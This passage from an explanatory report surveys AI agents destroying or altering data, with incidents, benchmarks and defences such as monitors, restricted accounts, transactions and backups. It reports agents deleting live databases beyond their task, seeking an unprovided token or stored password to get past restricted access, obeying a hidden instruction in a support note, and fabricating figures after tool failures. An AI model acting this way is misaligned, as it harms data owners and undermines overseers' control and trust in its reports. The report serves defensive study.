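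Text written before the deletion would be much better evidence. If the agent had noted, "This volume belongs only to staging," that would suggest it was mistaken about the scope, although written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced a model. Crane's post contains no such text. A researcher with the full record could also restart the agent many times from the moment before the deletion, clearly labelling the volume as production in half of the runs. If the agent deleted the volume much less often when it was labelled, that would suggest it originally didn't know what it was deleting.

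An angry reply can change what an agent writes, as happened in a case involving files rather than a database. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in some lecture notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he returned from lunch to a message saying that the agent had accidentally deleted his syllabus and notes and hadn't restored them. The agent asked whether he could recover them from Dropbox, an online storage service, which he later did. It blamed its "own carelessness" only after he answered "WTF!!!!". This second message added an apology to the facts Baude could already check in the folder, but it didn't explain what had gone wrong.

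In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's Antigravity coding tool says that an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro wiped an entire database while working on an administrator's access problem. When the user asked what had happened, the agent said it had been trying to reset a password. The empty database is evidence that something deleted the data, but the agent's statement is the only evidence of why.

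### A live database used as scratch space

A developer connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website, hosted on Supabase, and allowed it to run commands and repair problems with the database's structure. A command then caused data loss, in an incident that AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates to 28 July 2026.

The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing the structure of databases. Older versions of Prisma work out what a series of saved changes would produce by emptying a disposable "shadow" database and replaying the changes in it. The agent ran a seemingly harmless command that compares two structures, but it gave the address of the live database as the shadow, so Prisma emptied the live database. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), written for the company that makes Prisma, confirms that the tool wipes the shadow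 database at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt.

The reset affected all 22 tables. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), lists almost 130 entries about software tools, 21 saved comparisons, and the site's users, reviews and likes among the losses. Two tables disappeared because the saved changes were out of date and didn't include them. The other 20 presumably came back empty. An agent that later counted the site's users would get a valid answer of zero, with no error to indicate that users had been deleted. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

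This is a clear example of a wrong target. The developer had authorised changes to the structure, so it isn't obvious where the agent's authority ended, but repairing a structure doesn't normally include erasing the contents. Antipov reports that the agent stopped, checked for damage and told the developer about it without being asked. The agent's report is more useful than the PocketOS confession because the developer could verify the loss, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose the live address. The mechanism is well understood, but the public accounts all trace back to the developer's own posts, and no outsider has confirmed the details.

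Agents have also destroyed data in other ways. Madden describes an agent that was asked to change one field and ended up dropping 87 tables. The settings file pointed to the live database, and Madden blames the wording of database tools' warnings, which often name the option that overrides them. An agent trying to get a command to finish may add that option. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that a user of GPT-5.6 Sol posted a screenshot in July 2026 in which the agent said it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests" and cleared the database tables. Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together, and many begin by emptying the database they use.

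Backups can disappear with the data in these cases too. A developer named Grigorev let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources. He lost a database with 2.5 years of records and the snapshots he relied on as backups. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon's support team helped him restore the data within about a day.

### The deleted television season

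A much less certain example of an agent's error involved video files rather than a database. In October 2026, sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that Mastiff, which produces the Swedish version of the reality competition *The Challenge*, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of a season. The raw footage survived, but the backup system had failed. The broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027 so that editors could cut the season again.

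The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* describes how TV4's explanation changed. The broadcaster first blamed a technical fault and said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director then said that the deletion was not a case of an AI agent acting on its own. Finally, TV4 said its investigation had found that the cause was "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI.

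The second statement is consistent with an agent having deleted the files on a person's instructions, but the last one appears to rule that out. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* includes TV4's denial, but its headline still describes a deletion by an agent. TV4 hasn't released the details of its investigation, and Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. The edit was lost and the backup failed, but an agent's involvement hasn't been established.

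### Altered records

Public reports of alterations are harder to find than reports of deletions. In one documented case involving account balances, a user told Claude Code to close a single position on a cryptocurrency exchange and reported that the agent had also moved about 1,446 USDT, a digital currency tied to the US dollar, from a wallet for ordinary trading to one for futures contracts. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) recounts the case from the user's report on the software site GitHub.

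The transfer took almost all the USDT that was available in the first wallet. Apart from any fees, it left the combined total unchanged:

(*S* − 1,446) + (*F* + 1,446) = *S* + *F*

Here *S* and *F* are the starting balances of the ordinary and futures wallets. A check of the user's total holdings would have found no error, just as the shop's revenue total stayed the same when two amounts were swapped. The user noticed that the money was in the wrong place because owners watch their money closely. If an agent changed 1,446 delivery addresses in a customer table, the company might find out only when parcels went to the wrong addresses, and it might then blame an employee. Few alterations may have been reported because they are hard to detect, rather than because they are rare.

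### Cyera's collection of 188 cases

Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data security vendor Cyera, collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on incident trackers, safety research, the security press and online discussions. They prompted Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out damage by agents and sort it into groups, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases that they consider verified and relevant to businesses. They report that in 188 of these, an AI system directly harmed an organisation without an outside attacker.

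The paper reports 65 cases of deletion and 23 of "silent integrity failure", such as fabricated records or edits that quietly undid someone's work. The 65 cases include deleted files, code and cloud resources, so the figure is not a count of lost databases.

The totals are hard to interpret. The main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, which add up to 218, not 188 or 344. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but the article doesn't say so. It defines the 188 cases by the absence of an attacker in one place and by their effect on live business systems in another, while a post by Cyera says only that they "hit production". Two of the examples concern a personal trading account and one Windows user's hard drive, which are not clearly cases of harm to an organisation.

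The PocketOS entry shows a weakness in the verification. Halamish and Tokarev wrote that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although they published their article on 28 May, a month after Crane announced the recovery. They cross-checked references, but that helps only if the references are independent. A tracker entry based on early news reports repeats any errors in those reports and can look like a second source.

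Cyera published *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) in a series promoting the launch of its Agent Guardian product, so it also has a commercial interest in defining harm broadly. That doesn't make the cases false, and many link to public reports, but the individual cases are more useful than the total.

### What incident reports can establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen. If the commands are also available, as in the Prisma case, a report can show how it happened. Neither tells a company how likely its own agent is to delete its database. Suppose that *N* is the number of sessions in which agents could change live data, *p* is the chance of an unauthorised deletion in a session, and *r* is the share of deletions that someone reports publicly. Then:

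expected number of reports = *N* × *p* × *r*

A collection of incidents counts only the reports. The other values below are invented to show how many different risks could produce 65 reported deletions:

| Sessions | Share of deletions reported | Deletions | Risk per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10% | 650 | About 1 in 154,000 |
| 1 million | 10% | 650 | About 1 in 1,540 |
| 1 million | 1% | 6,500 | About 1 in 154 |

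Trends in reported cases have the same problem. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 public cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. They link the rise to the spread of coding agents, which would increase *N*. Publicity could also have increased *r*, since a developer who has read about PocketOS is more likely to post about a similar loss. The rise therefore doesn't show that agents became more dangerous per task.

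Dramatic losses are also more likely to be reported. A nine-second deletion with a written confession attracts more attention than a wrong postcode, and companies have reasons not to disclose either. Halamish and Tokarev expect that most incidents never become public.

### Tests that count unrequested changes

Controlled tests can provide the missing number of attempts. They can also detect changes that no user would notice, because the researchers know the state of the database before and after each task.

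*Agent-Diff* (2026) records the starting state *S*₀ and the final state *S*₁ and lists every row that the agent added, deleted or updated:

Δ*S* = Diff(*S*₀, *S*₁)

The researchers specify the changes that the task requires. For the shop's correction, the rule would require exactly one updated row in the orders table, with order number 1004 and an amount of €145. If the agent also changed order 1009, it would fail the task and score zero, even though it had corrected order 1004.

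The benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with the state that a correct run should produce, which is the comparison with *e*(*D*) described at the start. It covers 507 business cases. In a retail case, for example, the agent has to leave the right order, refund and support ticket in place, and the comparison detects a duplicate ticket or a refund for the wrong item. The agent may take any route to the correct result, so unusual but harmless steps don't count against it.

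A single pass-or-fail score fails both an agent that does nothing and one that finishes the task but deletes a table along the way, although only the second has caused harm. *Task Success Is Not Enough* therefore scores collateral damage separately from success in its 201 tasks. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) also judges the two separately, and found that agents could exceed their authority whether or not they completed the task.

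That benchmark provides a rate, which incident reports can't. Agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and more reasoning didn't consistently reduce this. They overstepped about as often when the action did no direct harm as when it threatened safety or privacy, so counting only damage would miss many of these actions. However, the 19.2% covers more than database changes, and the tasks were designed to test authorisation, so the figure doesn't mean that one in five ordinary requests ends in damaged data.

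Comparing a database's state before and after a task can also miss damage outside the tables compared. If researchers recreated the PocketOS task and compared only the staging database, they could miss the deletion of the live volume. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tests agents on harmless requests that they could complete without overstepping. It addresses this problem by requiring a log of every channel through which the agent could act out of scope. Messages need separate checks, because an email to the wrong customer may leave the orders table unchanged.

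### Who is responsible

After a deletion, the companies involved tend to blame different parts of the system. In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud service was down for 13 hours. Sources told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, resolve a problem without supervision, and that it had chosen to delete and recreate the environment. PC Gamer's *'The engineers let the AI resolve an issue without intervention'* reports that Amazon blamed an employee's misconfigured access controls and called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. Amazon said the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one region.

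Madden takes a similar position on databases and calls these incidents "tool failures". He argues that for years database tools have offered commands that destroy data, and users have taken the blame. His argument fits the Prisma case well, since a person could have entered the same wrong address and lost the same tables. The argument is also an advertisement for the new version of Prisma, which has no shadow database.

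Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and says he will write about the model's responsibility separately. He notes that he was using an expensive leading model with explicit safety rules. Abdelwahab accepts that Railway's token process and immediate deletion contributed. He also points out that the agent chose to delete something nobody had asked it to delete. Its permissions allowed the deletion but don't explain that choice.

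There is some evidence that unauthorised behaviour depends partly on the model. According to eWeek, OpenAI warned in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the model could be too persistent and assume that an action was allowed unless explicitly prohibited. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* found that the rate of unauthorised behaviour varied between models and between the programs that run them, which suggests that permissions alone don't explain it. But no combination of model and program was free of it, so choosing a better model doesn't make broad access safe.

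A simple model shows why the argument over a single cause is hard to settle. If *p* is the chance that an agent attempts an unauthorised deletion, *a* is the chance that its access allows it, *u* is the share of the data that nobody can recover, and *V* is the value of the data, then:

expected permanent loss = *p* × *a* × *u* × *V*

Halving any one of the first three factors halves the expected loss, whichever company controls it. At PocketOS, *u* was apparently close to zero in the end, though the formula leaves out the days of disruption. The values of *p* and *a* also aren't independent, because the agent's behaviour determined which permissions it had. The permissions were too broad, but the agent gained access to the live database only because it went looking for a token that Crane hadn't given it for its task.

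## Ways to detect, prevent and undo the errors

Railway could recover PocketOS's deleted data, but restoring a backup wouldn't correct an invented revenue figure, because the table behind it was never damaged. Instructing the agent to admit failure might prevent that kind of error.

### Giving the agent a way to report failure

The easiest safeguard against invented values is a short addition to the prompt. Sethi and colleagues required the model to begin its reply with either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" and to answer on the next line. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this reduced dishonest responses from 97 of 688 (14.10%) to six (0.87%), as mentioned earlier. Ninety-two responses improved and one got worse.

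Telling the model to verify the payload, without naming an alternative to answering, worked less well. The researchers still found 6.54% of responses dishonest when they added this instruction to the prompt, and 4.51% when they used it to replace the instruction to rely on the tool. They conclude that the model needs a named failure state, which is plausible. But the status line also makes the model commit to a judgement before it writes any value, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

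To avoid picking a defence that happened to suit their questions, the researchers split the 16 company systems into two halves before trying any. They compared five candidates on one half, then ran the winner once on the other. The 0.87% covers both halves, so it includes questions that helped them choose. On the held-out half alone, which gives a cleaner test, adding the status line to CrewAI's prompt cut the dishonest rate from 28.29% to 6.09%. The same line cut the rate from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's prompt and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents'. The defence therefore works in other frameworks, but it leaves more dishonesty there than under the researchers' own short prompt.

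Software could also check for the status line, holding back any reply that lacks it and replacing any reply marked FAILED with a standard error message. Across four sets of responses, 46% to 49% of those without the line were fabrications, while over 99.6% of those marked FAILED were honest reports. Replacing the FAILED replies is still useful because some correctly said FAILED and then gave a false excuse.

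The benchmark doesn't measure how often the status line makes a model reject good data, because every payload in it was unusable. A model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. Such false alarms could matter a great deal when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 lookups return unusable data. At the benchmark's rates, the status line would prevent about 13 dishonest answers. If it also made the model reject 2% of the usable payloads, the model would withhold 198 good answers. An owner might accept that because she can ask again after a refusal, but she would need to know the false-alarm rate to decide.

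The line also depends on the model detecting the error. If eight of ten rows are intact, the data can look usable, and the model could mistakenly write OK above a total of €1,250.

### Checking the answer against the tool's output

Another approach is to let the agent answer and then check what it wrote. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* tests this with a Monitor, which combines a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) with ordinary code. An early version asked the model whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones, because the model was judging facts it couldn't verify. The final version therefore leaves most of the checking to code.

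Suppose the shop's agent receives all ten orders and replies, "Total revenue was €1,642." The Monitor has four checks for a final answer:

1. Grounding: code looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and finds no €1,642. On its own, this check would also reject the correct €1,487, which appears in no single row, so the recomputation below runs before any veto.
2. Surface: if an answer contains no value to check, such as "Revenue was strong", the Monitor asks the agent to restate it. This answer contains one, so it moves on.
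3. Recomputation: because the question asks for a total, code adds up the ten amounts, gets €1,487 and vetoes the answer.
4. Drift: for answers that survive the code, a language model checks whether they address the question. "The largest order was €310" would fail here, although the figure is real.

After a veto, the agent receives a correction and may revise its answer once. If it now replies €1,487, the answer matches the recomputed value and passes the drift check.

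The Monitor also steps in earlier. Once a tool call has visibly failed, the stronger model reviews each further step and can advise the agent, for instance to stop repeating a call that will never succeed. The study compared the full Monitor with a "code-only" version, which leaves out the drift check, and with an "honesty prompt", the instruction to report unavailable data described earlier:

| Runs with an injected fault | No safeguard | Honesty prompt | Code-only Monitor | Full Monitor |
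|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 45.6% | 44.9% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabrications | 17.3% | 13.7% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Fabrications after partial data | 38.3% | 40% | 40.7% | 32.1% |

The honesty prompt prevented almost as many fabrications as the code-only Monitor and adds almost no overhead, but it didn't help agents find the right answer. The full Monitor helped the two Llama models most, raising correct answers from 19% to 39% for the smaller one and from 33% to 55% for the larger. With it, Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points.

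Some of the improvement probably comes from the stronger model's advice during the run rather than from the final checks, but the study didn't test the two separately. The advice is also the main expense, adding 6.4 model calls per run to the agent's own 11 steps. A company could instead spend that money on using the stronger model as its agent, but the study didn't compare the two options.

The code's grounding check rejects an answer only if none of its main values appears in the tool outputs, so an answer can pass with an invented figure if it also contains a real one. The recomputation check covers only single sums, averages and counts. It sometimes misread the question and rejected correct answers, for example when a task asked for a converted total.

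### Why a truncated total passes

The Monitor is weakest when the tool returns partial data, as the table's last row shows. If the tool returns only eight of the shop's ten orders and the agent reports €1,250, the Monitor's code adds up the same eight rows, gets €1,250 and approves the answer. In the earlier notation, it compares the answer with *f*(*z*), but the owner needs *f*(*D*). The advice doesn't help either, because it begins only after a visible error. The Monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs.

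### Making gaps visible at the source

Neither the agent nor a checker can see rows that are missing from the payload, so the database or the tool has to report the gap. One way is to turn a doubtful result into an explicit error. In the experiment that changed only the payload, agents answered correctly in 42.0% of runs after a misleading fragment and in 60.5% after a plain statement that the data was unavailable. Replacing the fragment helped because every task had another route to the data, and agents were more likely to use it when told of the problem. Sethi and colleagues also suggest converting silent failures into marked errors before they reach the model, but haven't tested this.

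The tool can only raise an error if it can tell that a result is incomplete. Four kinds of added information would help in the shop:

| What the tool adds | What it exposes | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| The number of matching orders, counted in the database | Only eight of ten orders arrived | A query for list prices that returns all ten rows |
| A total calculated in the database | The agent reports €1,250 instead of €1,487 | Two swapped amounts |
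| The time of the data | The figures come from last night's copy | A clerk's typing error |
| The order number beside each amount | An invented order, or an amount moved to the wrong order | A missing order, since all the other links work |

The count has to come from a separate query. If the tool counts only the rows it is about to send, it will report eight rows and deliver eight, even when others are missing. The tool should also take the count and the rows from the same moment, because a new order placed between the two queries could cause a false alarm. Even a separate count won't reveal that the service has misread a filter. In the people-search service that didn't recognise "vice_president", a count with the same filter would also have been zero.

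Software should compare the numbers and refuse to pass on an incomplete result as a success. Leaving the comparison to the model would be risky because Qwen3-235B often ignored an accurate checklist. *AgentNLQ* (2026) describes an agent that turns questions into SQL and lets operators set a maximum number of rows for its queries. This limit keeps large tables out of the model's context but creates partial results, so the software should indicate in the payload when the limit has cut something off.

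Linking each figure to its source record is the best defence here against made-up data. If each flight in Hoang's experiment had needed a link to a saved search result, the made-up flight UA123 would have had no result to link to. Code has to attach the links, because a model can invent a reference as easily as a flight. This is simplest in a design like Hoang's direct one, where the rows reach the screen without passing through the model. For a total, the link should lead to the query and the list of orders included in the total.

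Programs written by agents need a different check, since they may run long after the agent has finished. One simple test is to disconnect the database, run the program and require it to stop with an error. The revenue script that fell back on sample orders would fail this test, which would expose the fallback before the owner relied on it.

### Limiting what the agent can change

An agent that only answers questions doesn't need permission to write to the database. If its account can read the orders but not change them, the agent can't overwrite them through that account, whatever SQL it produces. *AgentNLQ* describes a filter that blocks statements such as INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE and DROP. A filter can miss a harmful statement, but the database will still refuse to run it if the account doesn't have permission.

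Agents that edit records need some write access, and a moderate restriction may protect less than it appears to. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave agents tasks such as freeing disk space or clearing out a test system. Some agents used the account that comes with a standard installation, usually one with full powers, and others had a restricted account. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, the restricted account couldn't run the special commands that remove or empty a whole table or database. But it could still change and delete records, so it could empty a table with an ordinary DELETE that set no condition.

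The researchers checked whether protected rows were permanently lost, including rows in a backup copy of the orders table that sat beside the live data. Each percentage covers 432 runs with four small open models:

| Database | All protected data, full access | All protected data, restricted | Original records only, full access | Original records only, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
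| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0.0% |

On PostgreSQL and MySQL, restricting the agents' account mainly saved the backup copy. It barely protected the original records, because the account still allowed agents to delete rows. Many of the runs in which they did so involved a support note with a hidden instruction to delete cancelled orders. In the disk-space task, agents also worked around the restriction by deleting rows from a table after the database blocked them from dropping or emptying it. This happened in 6 of 36 runs on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. On Valkey, most of the original losses came from commands that empty a whole database, which the restricted account couldn't run.

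Small differences in the table mean little, because each database had only 12 types of task and Kaya and colleagues separated original records from backup copies only after seeing their first results. They also make a database tool, and they didn't test any leading model. Still, the mechanism is simple enough to expect elsewhere, since a permission prevents damage only if it excludes the operation that the agent would use.

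Restricting the agent's account also does little if the agent can find the password to a more powerful one. The researchers had stored such a password in an application table. Agents with restricted accounts found it in 106 of 4,032 runs and used it in 24. In 18 of those 24, they needed it to make a change to the table's structure that the user had requested but their own account couldn't make. The PocketOS agent's search for a token was similar, so companies should keep such credentials out of any file or table that an agent can read.

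Test and live systems need separate accounts as well as separate databases. In another part of the experiment, a script ran a cleanup meant for the test system on the live one. Neither the restricted account nor a filter on dangerous commands prevented the loss, because the same account was allowed to delete rows in both. Replit's separation of development and live databases guards against this kind of mistake, as long as the development account can't open the live database. The separation doesn't help when the agent's task is to edit live records.

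### Checking an edit before it becomes permanent

The before-and-after comparison that researchers use to test agents can also catch unintended changes in real edits. If the agent corrects order 1004 with an update that names one cell, the software can check that only that cell changed before accepting the edit. DELEGATE-52's test with tools offers little evidence about this method because its writing tool replaced whole files.

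The comparison needs an accurate expected result. For example, it won't catch an amount of €154 in order 1004 unless the software has a record that the owner asked for €145. When the request is "clean up the table", nobody has listed the permitted changes, so a person has to read the differences.

Database transactions let software inspect an agent's edit before keeping it. A transaction groups changes so that the database either commits them all or rolls them all back. The software can start a transaction, let the agent make its update, compare the tables and commit only if the result is right. However, some commands can't be rolled back in some databases. When Kaya and colleagues deleted a table inside a transaction and then rolled it back, PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table, but MySQL and MariaDB had already committed the deletion.

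An edit can also become wrong while the agent is still planning it. Suppose the agent reads that order 1004 is €150, and a clerk changes it to €147 before the agent acts. The update can include the old amount as a condition:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET amount_paid = 145
WHERE order_id = 1004 AND amount_paid = 150;
```

The database now changes nothing because no row meets both conditions, and the software can prompt the agent to reread the data. A stricter check would compare version numbers and reject the edit if anything in the row had changed, even a delivery note.

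*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off with scripted operations on PostgreSQL. When another change had occurred but was harmless, a version check blocked 80% of the edits, and a guard that watched for changes anywhere blocked all of them. A guard that checked specific conditions in the row blocked none, and it let through no unsafe edits of the kinds it covered. But it missed all five additional hazards outside those conditions. In the shop, such a hazard would be an accountant closing the month's books in another table, which the update above doesn't check.

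### Transactions across several tools

A database transaction doesn't cover an agent that also edits files and sends messages. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, treat the whole task as one transaction. Their system works as follows:

1. The agent edits a temporary version of the files, which it can read back as if the changes were real.
2. Messages and other external actions wait in an outbox.
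3. The system records which results influenced each edit and message.
4. When the task is finished, the system checks everything together against the user's intent, the agent's authority and company policy.
5. It either applies the edits and releases the approved messages, or discards them.

In a test of 45 workflows containing risks such as large deletions and messages derived from secret data, an unprotected agent completed the harmful action every time. Existing kinds of defence stopped 14 of these actions before they took effect, and Cordon stopped all 45. In a separate test that rolled back five failed runs, the median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could resume correctly in all 15 checks.

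The perfect score partly reflects the choice of cases, because Chen and colleagues built the workflows around risks that their system is designed to detect. They also used only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their prototype's temporary version covers files and the effects of commands on them. The prototype can't undo a change made through a tool it doesn't control, so it would have to block or hold back a command to an unsupported remote database. These checks might also miss a plausible wrong amount, since changing €175 to €157 might break no policy if the agent had permission to edit the orders.

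Guards can also block correct work. This is harder to see in a test built from harmful cases, so tests of a guard should include harmless edits too. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) examines 147 incidents on a platform where agents write software. In 12 of them, the platform's checks rejected correct work. One agent spent 107 turns without getting any change accepted, because a misdiagnosis had locked it out of the file that contained the fault. The study covers one system, and the team that ran it diagnosed the incidents, so these figures don't give a general rate.

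### Trying changes on a branch

For larger changes, an agent can work on a database branch, a separate version that it can edit without affecting the original. The branch shares unchanged data with the original, so creating it doesn't require a full copy. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adds loyalty tiers for customers. The agent makes a branch and adds an empty column, then makes a second branch from that one and fills in the column. Tests show that almost every customer is in the lowest tier. The agent returns to the first branch and makes a third from it, with better thresholds. This version passes the tests, and the agent merges it into the main database.

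Agents use branches heavily. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents on Neon, a database service, created 20 times more branches than people and performed 50 times more rollbacks. Current databases handle this poorly at scale. Ang and colleagues found that Neon took 25 times longer than Dolt, another database with branches, to create a branch and 1,500 times longer to switch between them. Dolt, however, became 5 to 4,000 times slower at reading data as branches and changes accumulated. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports that none of the five systems tested, including Neon and Dolt, completed a benchmark of agent workloads.

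These limits matter for an agent that explores thousands of possibilities. A shop owner who wants to try one cleanup needs a single branch, so speed is unlikely to be a problem for her. Merging is the greater risk. If order 1011 arrives while the agent is working, replacing the live table with the branch would delete that order, so the software has to merge only the agent's changes. BranchBench doesn't test this situation, because it assumes that nobody else is using the database.

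### Asking a person to confirm

A person can stop a harmful change that passes every automatic check, but only if the approval request shows what will happen. *AskDB* (2025), a database assistant, presents a plan and then asks for a second confirmation before it runs commands such as TRUNCATE, which empties a table, or DROP, which removes it. A rule that covers only those commands would miss an agent that deletes rows instead, as agents did in the disk-space task.

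An approval request is more useful if it states the effect of the action, such as "Delete 10 of 10 rows from the live orders table." The software, not the agent, should generate this sentence from a trial run, because the agent may be wrong about which database it is connected to. A mistaken agent could describe the live table as a test copy, and the owner would approve the deletion based on the same mistake.

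The approval should also expire. In Chen and colleagues' design, it covers one action on one target for a limited time, so an agent can't use permission to delete a test table to delete a live one later. Asking for confirmation does little to prevent errors in ordinary answers, because someone would have to check every figure before approving it, which would defeat the purpose of asking an agent.

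### Restoring data after a harmful change

Once a database has committed a change, recovery usually depends on a backup. Kaya and colleagues ran scripted mistakes on four databases with and without the minimum backup that each vendor recommends. None of the mistakes caused permanent loss when that backup was in place. Without it, 17 of 21 did on PostgreSQL, 18 of 21 on both MySQL and MariaDB, and 15 of 17 on SQLite.

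This was close to a best case because the researchers made the backup just after loading the data, and no legitimate changes followed before the mistake. In a working shop, restoring last night's copy would remove today's orders unless the database had also kept a log of changes that it could replay. SQLite's backup was a plain copy of the file, with no such log. On MySQL and MariaDB, the restore recovered all the data but left in place an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created.

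A backup also has to be stored apart from the live data, in a place where the agent's account can't delete it. Of the 392 full-access runs in which agents caused permanent loss across all nine databases, 215 destroyed only the backup stored beside the live orders. In most of these, the user had asked the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the list omitted the backup. PocketOS's backups likewise disappeared from its dashboard along with the volume that held them.

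Restoring a whole database is excessive for one wrong edit, so some systems reverse individual actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes two such systems. SagaLLM prepares an action to undo each step of a workflow and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS records its agents' actions, and a separate undo agent reverses them, starting with the most recent.

If *a* is an action and *a*⁻¹ its reverse, undoing it restores the original data *D* when:

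*a*⁻¹(*a*(*D*)) = *D*

Undoing an edit by writing back the old value assumes that nothing else has changed in the meantime. If the agent lowers order 1004 from €150 to €145 and a clerk then corrects it to €147, an undo that writes back €150 would erase the clerk's correction. The undo should therefore restore the old amount only if the current one is still €145, the same kind of condition that protected the original edit.

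Some actions can't be fully undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that software can always restore an agent's context to an earlier state, but can only partly restore the outside world. An agent can send a second email to apologise for the first, but it can't make the customer forget the first one. Even data that software could delete may survive a rollback that doesn't cover it. On the platform that Shaikh and colleagues studied, an event log kept entries from six runs because nothing cleared it between them. A test that required exactly one event kept finding more, so it rejected correct code.

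The agent's context and the data also have to return to the same point. If the software restores the orders table but leaves the conversation unchanged, the agent may act as if its correction were still in place. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both together and keeps a separate memory of the failed attempt so the agent doesn't repeat it.

These methods help only after someone notices the damage, and the agent's own account isn't enough. In at least 149 of the 739 damaging runs that Kaya and colleagues examined, the agent left no usable description of what it had changed, mostly because it ran out of turns before writing a report. An owner can find what to restore by comparing the current database with an earlier copy, which would also show changes the agent never knew it had made.
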